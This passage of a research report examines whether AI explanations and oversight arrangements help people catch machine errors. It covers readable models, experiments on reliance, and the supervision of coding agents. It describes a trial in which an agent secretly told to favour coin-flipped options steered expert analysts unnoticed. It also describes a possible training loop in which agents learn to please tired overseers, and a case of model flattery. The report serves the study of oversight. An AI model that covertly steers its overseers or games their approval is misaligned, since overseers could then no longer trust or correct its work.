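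Designers could build this kind of check into the explanations. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns about explanations that win approval but have little to do with the truth. He proposes that an AI system should record, with every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. For example, "I kept the newer version because the older one refers to a page we deleted" implies that the system would have kept the older version if the page still existed, and a colleague can test that. A system can also invent the condition, but an invented one may fail the test. Lumbroso offers a few cases from his own work as illustrations, not as evidence that the method improves oversight.

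### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that much of the effort to explain complex models is a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, users cannot tell whether theirs is among the other 10%. For decisions that seriously affect people's lives, she wants designers to use models that people can read instead. Lundberg and Lee agree with part of this: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

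Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules for predicting new arrests in data from Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can read them in a few seconds and object, for instance, to the use of sex.

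Being able to object to what a model has learned can matter more than a small gain in accuracy. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One readable model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with generalised additive models and found them about as accurate as the best black-box models they tried. Doctors could see the curve for asthma and correct it.

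Rudin concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth. The evidence for this is good when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income or blood pressure. In a 2018 competition to explain black-box models of credit risk, her team submitted a readable model instead, and its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best black boxes. But some outcomes in this kind of data are hard for any model to predict, which leaves a complex model little room to do better. A readable model also takes work to build, and people can still misunderstand it. One of the two tools that data scientists misread in Kaur's study displayed a readable model.

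The main objection is that many systems do not work with tables. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody could write a useful short list of rules about pixels, and the same is true of the tokens in a text. Image and language models have to form their own intermediate concepts, which people struggle to read. Rudin's group has built image models that support a label by showing similar parts of training photographs, such as another bird's beak, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But a deep network still determines what counts as similar. Nobody has built a model that a person can read from beginning to end and that writes text or recognises images as well as current systems do.

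For these tasks, a deployer who wants current performance has to accept a black box and test whatever explanations come with it. The objection does not justify a bank's using a language model to score loan applications from a dozen numbers, because a readable model may do that job just as well.

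## Do explanations help people catch the machine's errors?

Even an explanation that describes a model correctly may not help the person who reads it. It might make a loan officer trust the model more and rate it higher in a survey, or agree with it more often, or it might help the officer tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Oversight depends on this last ability, which can stay the same or get worse while trust and agreement rise.

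As defined earlier, *c* is the share of a machine's errors that an operator corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the operator overrules. An explanation that simply persuades people to accept the machine's answers lowers both, so they overrule fewer right answers but also catch fewer errors. An explanation clearly improves judgement if it raises *c* without raising *f*, or lowers *f* without lowering *c*.

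Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people judge the machine's advice or just make them agree with it more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anyone who agreed with it more often scored higher, whether or not they had judged it.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

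The simplest method is to count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. But people who give the same answer as the AI may have chosen it anyway, so in most of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change their minds. About half of the experiments used two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right at first. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when only they were right at first.

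Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 scans are normal. Both are right on 60 scans and both are wrong on 5. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the doctor is right on 15. The table compares two kinds of explanation using invented numbers, on the assumption that the doctor never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
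|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches to the AI's right answer | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Doctor keeps own right answer | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 81 | 89 | 82 |
| Final answers that are correct | 79 | 79 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor agree with the AI on eight more scans, but the number of correct answers does not change. The informative explanation hardly affects agreement but adds seven correct answers. A study that measured only agreement would miss the benefit of the informative explanation.

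These measures evaluate reliance by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this from evaluating the person's strategy. Doctors who follow an AI that is usually more accurate than they are may have made a sensible choice even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI's suggestions influenced their choices, but adding a simple explanation of which patient details had most affected each suggestion did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

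### Readable models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's estimate. Others also saw its formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment but gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

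Participants who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, and in that sense understood it. But they followed its good estimates no more closely than participants who used a more complex model and saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's estimate unchanged.

The researchers also included apartments that the model would overprice, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula, including the amount added per bathroom, gave estimates closer to the inflated price than participants who could not. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

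In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made the mistakes harder to correct. In the last experiment, some participants read a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

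The formula did help the researchers, who used it to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. A readable model can therefore help a designer find faults, as the pneumonia model did, even if it does not help an operator judging one case after another.

### Explanations that persuade

If an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can raise their scores just by leading them to accept more of its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had usually involved such an AI, so they chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

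They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages in the reviews or short written arguments for the test questions.

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate, but people who saw its answer and confidence were 89% accurate. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were 88% accurate, which was not significantly different. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the tasks. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and, on beer reviews and law questions,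 less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become more careful.

On the law questions, one of the researchers prepared the arguments, including those for wrong answers. One group saw an argument for the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, another for its second choice. In this group, 63% found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of people who saw no arguments, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

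Persuasion is not always harmful. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet in a randomised trial, its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. Hildt suggests that the lack of reasons for the alerts may have contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alarms. If she is right, explanations that only made dispatchers agree with the system more often might save lives, but they would not help dispatchers notice when it was wrong.

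### Heat maps in medicine

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Without AI they were 73% accurate. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

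The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without image explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations may have helped a little, but the difference was not statistically significant, and most of the loss in accuracy remained.

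In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They first saw the plain images, then a heat map of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. The table shows how often participants were right at each stage.

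| | Plain X-ray | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, the heat map did not improve accuracy, which rose only after participants saw the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, although Rainey and colleagues report no statistically significant effect for these cases. The clearest evidence against the heat maps comes from examinations that showed an abnormality, where accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heat map, a statistically significant drop.

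Everyone in this experiment who saw the diagnosis also saw the heat map, so the experiment cannot show what the heat map would add to a finished product. Another limitation is that many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones. But a more conventional test with specialists had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas had influenced it. The further gain of 0.8 points was not significant.

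### Explaining a model's bias

An explanation can also describe a general weakness of the model. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or refuse parole in cases based on the COMPAS data. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Exactly half of the recommendations were right.

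Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the charts and 56.6% with them, not a significant difference. Their accuracy was close to 60% throughout. Because half of the recommendations were right, these averages determine *c* and *f*. Participants rejected about 51% of the wrong recommendations without the charts and 53% with them, but they also rejected 32% and 34% of the right ones. If the charts had any effect, they made people slightly more sceptical of all the advice.

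Daish and colleagues report that decisions became fairer. They calculated the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and their accuracy for white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between male and female candidates also shrank, from 24.5 to 17.2 and then 11.0 points.

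However, each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups may easily get three out of four white candidates right and only two out of four Black candidates. By chance alone, that person's gap would average about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that the apparent improvement may come largely from the larger number of cases.

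### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers in harder mazes, but made little difference in easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow, and when a correct answer earned more money.

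An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a correct answer earns £1 and the AI is right 90% of the time. A check that reveals every error and leads to the right answer is then worth 10p on average. If someone would pay 50p to avoid the effort of solving a hard maze, it makes sense for them to accept the AI's answer. But if the AI also draws its route, they can look for mistakes by following the line to see whether it runs through a wall. They might pay only 5p to avoid that effort, so checking is worthwhile. In an easy maze, they might also pay only 5p to avoid solving it themselves, so the drawing makes little difference.

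If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking its answer is worth 1p on average, which doesn't justify even the effort of following the drawn route. An explanation that gets people to check a mediocre system may therefore not be enough to make them check a very good one, unless mistakes cost much more.

Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. They argue that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the answer, and that setting out the AI's reasoning does not necessarily do this. They also think that in most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

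This account fits most of the negative results. Even with key words highlighted, people must still read a review to be sure of its tone. Assessing an argument for an answer to a legal question takes about as much thought as answering the question. A heat map can direct a radiographer to part of a bone, but the radiographer must still decide whether it is broken. In parole decisions, nobody can check in advance whether a prisoner will reoffend.

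The apartment experiments fit less well. The formula showed that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and the arithmetic was easy, but people still missed the mistake. They needed something to draw their attention to the odd combination of rooms. An explanation that makes an error easy to check may therefore fail if nothing prompts the operator to check.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results from a test of a real hospital tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. The tool considers only how severe the COVID-19 is, so in two of the ten test cases it would send home a patient who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. A list of the factors behind its advice could in principle alert a doctor to what the tool had left out.

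The 23 health professionals in the study did not report significantly more trust, satisfaction or understanding when they saw such a list. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but made some participants rely too much on the tool. Everyone judged five cases without explanations and then five different cases with them, so practice or the choice of patients may account for some of the change.

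### Do people and AI do better together?

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. They often express an effect as *g*, the difference between two average results divided by a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

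The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) covers 420 papers, almost all of them new, in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI by itself.

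Unlike many single experiments, *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is the best recent evidence for explanations, but it compares different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. It also measures overall performance, which can rise simply because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, so it does not show that explanations help people catch errors.

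### What short experiments cannot show

Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used people without relevant expertise and seven used a simulated AI. Such participants have little to lose from a mistake. A doctor responsible for a patient has a stronger reason to check, and may know enough to see that an explanation makes no medical sense. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had that knowledge, and the explanations hardly helped them, but they too had little to lose, because they were judging descriptions of patients they would never treat.

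As in the earlier experiments on displays and automation bias, the machines made far more mistakes than most deployers would tolerate. The AI was wrong on 16% of Bansal's reviews, 43% of Rainey's X-ray examinations and half of the parole cases. These experiments may therefore overestimate how many errors explanations would help operators catch at work.

Operators might become better at using explanations with practice. A radiographer who sees heat maps every day and later learns the true diagnoses might discover which patterns tend to accompany the machine's errors. Or the radiographer might stop looking at the heat maps after a few hundred uneventful cases. Rainey's participants saw three examinations each, in a survey designed to take about 15 minutes, which is too short to reveal either change.

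## What changes when the system is an AI agent doing expert work?

In most experiments so far, the system answered one question at a time and the researchers knew the right answer. An AI agent takes on a whole task. If a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data analysis, to find out why a website is slow, it may read hundreds of files, write a test, run it, change the code and run the test again. It decides most of these steps itself.

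Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the operator of an agent has two jobs. The operator is both a user who wants the task finished and an overseer who has to authorise the agent's actions, foresee what they might damage and check the results. These jobs conflict because every pause to check delays the operator's own work.

### More output than anyone can read

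Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In practice, agents correct many of their own mistakes. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* gave six models 40 statistical programming tasks, and success rose from 84% to 97% when the models could run and revise their code. Self-correction makes agents more useful, but it also gives operators less reason to check their work closely.

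People supervising agents may not have time to check their work closely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in these sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

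Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, a waiting agent does little harm and the operator can take longer to check, even though figures like these make the person look like the problem. Anthropic is also an extreme case, since it sells agents and has organised its own work around them.

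### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour using Claude Code to study a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it.

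All the analysts had passed a test on estimating cause and effect from data, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%, but had not said how to measure it. The analysts had to settle this and three other questions of method before making their recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, which the table explains.

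| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly and adjust for known differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
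| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

Competent analysts could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the result. Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 6%, and farms spend 5% more to achieve this. The service passes the board's test if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fails if the analyst measures yield per unit of cost, because that gain is only about 1% (1.06 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.01). Which measure to use depends on whether the board cares more about land or money.

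For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts guessed that it had these instructions, according to a German account of the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

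On the four questions of method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, they would have matched the coin about half the time, so some of these matches were luck. Suppose the agent settled a share *s* of the decisions, and the analysts would have made the rest the same way whatever it favoured. They would then match it in *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of cases, which equals 86% when *s* is 72%. Herdagdelen and colleagues report the same figure as a difference, with an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it.

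When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. But in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so the switching figures presumably rest on few cases. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

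#### The recommendation and the reasons for it

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a weaker effect. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured, but the group was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The researchers also checked whether the agent led people to recommend something their own estimate did not support, such as extending a service that had failed the board's test. The estimated effect was 23 points, also not statistically significant.

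The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service knowing only which options the agent had favoured on the four questions of method, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure. The result is plausible, though, because an analyst who has accepted a measure and a method will usually accept the conclusion they lead to.

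Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The other 85% may have known they were influenced, since people asked to justify a decision normally give reasons and have no particular cause to say who suggested them. But people can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. A deployer therefore cannot rely on asking a report's author how much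 an AI agent shaped it.

#### Analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI (six of 11) contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent (three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

This large difference suggests that the agent did much of the technical work well. But the 11 had chosen which group to join, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. A coin flip decided only what the agent favoured, so the trial provides much stronger evidence about the agent's influence than about its benefits.

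The researchers acknowledge other limitations. They used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. More experience or education did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a study of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

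The most important limitation is that the agent had instructions to take a side. Without such instructions, an agent still had preferences, choosing the same combination of five options in 91% of test runs, but the trial does not show whether it would have argued for those choices as persistently.

### Over-trust or reasonable persuasion?

Earlier sections defined automation bias and appropriate reliance by whether the machine's output was right or wrong. Those definitions do not work here because both options were defensible. An analyst who chose either option made no error that an overseer could have caught, and the formula for the value of oversight depends on a count of errors. Herdagdelen and colleagues make the same point about most research on over-reliance.

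There is a good case that the analysts behaved sensibly. They knew little about farming, the agent gave them honest arguments, and its code was mostly sound. Either option would do, so spending another half hour choosing might have gained them nothing. Many people would accept a colleague's suggestion for the same reasons.

The analysts can be criticised because the agent's reasons would have been just as convincing for the other option. Had they compared the arguments on both sides, they would mostly have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. Instead, the coin flip that determined the agent's preference decided about 72% of their choices. It is reasonable to be persuaded by a good argument, but a lead analyst is supposed to ask for the opposing one. According to KIberblick, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and the analysts often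 did not ask.

An analyst working without an agent would not necessarily be neutral either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) re-examines a study in which many researchers analysed the same question about immigration, and their estimates shifted towards their own attitudes. When two coding agents received instructions containing an anti-immigration view, their estimates hardly moved. One agent's estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. An agent may therefore sometimes replace a researcher's political bias with a non-political preference.

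Human researchers prefer different methods, so a reader who compares several studies can see that the answer depends on the method. If the teams all use one model, their studies may agree because the model uses the same method every time. 凤凰网 reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus, including in research on AI safety. It would require widespread use, and in early 2026 only 20% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had adopted coding agents.

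It can also be hard to tell a matter of preference from a mistake. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an agent to do the same survey analysis in two programming languages. The agent estimated effects for individuals in one language and for the whole population in the other. Nesta considered neither choice wrong, but the agent seemed to have based each on the most popular software library in that language rather than on the research question.

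In another of Nesta's tests, different modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's analysts had found that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent did not detect this in any run. An operator who treated the choice of method as a matter of preference would have missed this error.

The analysts' individual choices are therefore easier to defend than the way an organisation might use their signatures. A board that reads a signed recommendation assumes the analyst weighed the important choices. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on decisions its author barely considered. In this trial, much of the analysis would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because it followed a coin flip instead of anyone's reasons.

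### Approving an agent's actions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, which puts a human in the loop. Users can also let it approve its own actions and step in when they see a problem, which puts them on the loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

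Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have shifted from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the figures would look similar if people were supervising less. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who stops approving actions can intervene only by interrupting, so interruptions should become more common even if that person looks at less of the work. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. Among the reasons Anthropic identified, 32% were to supply missing information or correct the agent, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or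 doing too much. The data do not show how many errors users missed.

Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep receiving permission requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. If nearly every request is harmless, approving nearly all of them is correct, so a high approval rate does not show that someone has stopped reading. But the person gets little practice in refusing, and the search experiments described earlier suggest that rare problems are easy to miss.

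Step-by-step approval is also less common on complex tasks, where it might matter most. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents its customers had built. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Most of these actions could do little harm, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether its customers checked the work later.

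The agent can also ask the operator for a decision. When Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This can give the operator a real say in the result, but the analysts in the trial also had a say, and they usually took the option the agent recommended.

### Understanding code that AI wrote

An engineer who lets an agent write a program becomes the operator of software they did not write. Unlike the numbers inside a learned model, the program is in a language people can read, so it is a black box only if nobody has read it carefully. Reading it takes up some of the time the agent saved.

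Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers tended to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding and fixing even simple faults. Both shortcuts save time, but an agent may depart from its plan, and a test only checks what its author thought of. If the same agent wrote the program and the test, one misunderstanding can affect both.

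*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a January 2026 paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested whether people understand code that they wrote with AI. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and the others without. In a quiz straight afterwards, taken without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer needs. The programmers with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

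Some participants used the assistant mainly to ask about concepts, and they scored much better than those who had it do the coding. They chose this approach themselves, so they may have been keener to learn. The experiment also used a chat assistant, not an agent, and tested people's knowledge immediately after a short task. It shows that people can produce working code without learning much about it, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose what they already know.

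An operator may not need to understand every line of code an agent writes. In another 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Knowledge of the subject helped users more than coding skill, and users with that knowledge recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. An accountant who cannot read code might still notice that a program has counted an invoice twice, but would probably not notice that it stores customers' passwords unprotected, because that does not show in the accounts.

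### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs attention, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. These fade when someone mostly approves the agent's work, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or do the task by hand. This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation to people who write code or reports.

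Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them and may count approvals as a sign of success, a step that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers train the agent on these approvals, it will produce more such summaries, which are harder to check properly, and the next overseer will approve them even more readily. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval when the aim is correct work.

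Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. As earlier sections described, research on older automation supports the claim that people pay less attention to systems that seldom need them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite users' own accounts of boredom and studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking and skills. One study found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it supports their conclusion only indirectly, since brain connectivity during essay writing does not measure how well someone finds an agent's mistakes.

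The feedback loop is a conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". It is plausible because training on user feedback has already made a model flatter people, as in OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. But flattery appeals to alert users too, so that case does not show that models learn to exploit tired ones. Mitchell and colleagues also don't present a study that followed people who supervised agents for months and measured whether they caught fewer errors, though they call for research on this.

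They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a multi-step plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt.

Anthropic's field data strengthen this objection. The most experienced users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as new ones, which suggests that long use does not simply make people passive. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own employees needed to intervene fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that the agent has improved. On this view, people lose skills they no longer need, such as remembering a library's commands,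 and gain others, such as knowing when an agent is about to go wrong.

This reply is strong but not conclusive. People who interrupt more often do not necessarily catch a larger share of errors, and people who found agents hard to supervise may have stopped using them before their 750th session. The data also cover only a few months, while a skill may take years to fade.

A deployer would find it hard to check which account fits its own staff. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a recent review of tests that measure how well people use generative AI. Among the studies it covered, the review found no validated test of the full set of skills an individual needs to control agents, such as setting permissions, recovering from errors and checking the work independently.

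## Which measures keep human judgement effective?

A deployer can change how people work with a model without understanding its inner workings. For example, a hospital can decide when its doctors see the AI's answer, how often they work without it, and who counts its mistakes. Such a measure improves judgement if operators correct a larger share of the machine's errors (*c* in the earlier formula) without overruling many more of its right answers (*f*). Most of the measures below have been tested only in short experiments, and several of those for AI agents are still proposals.

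### Thinking before seeing the answer

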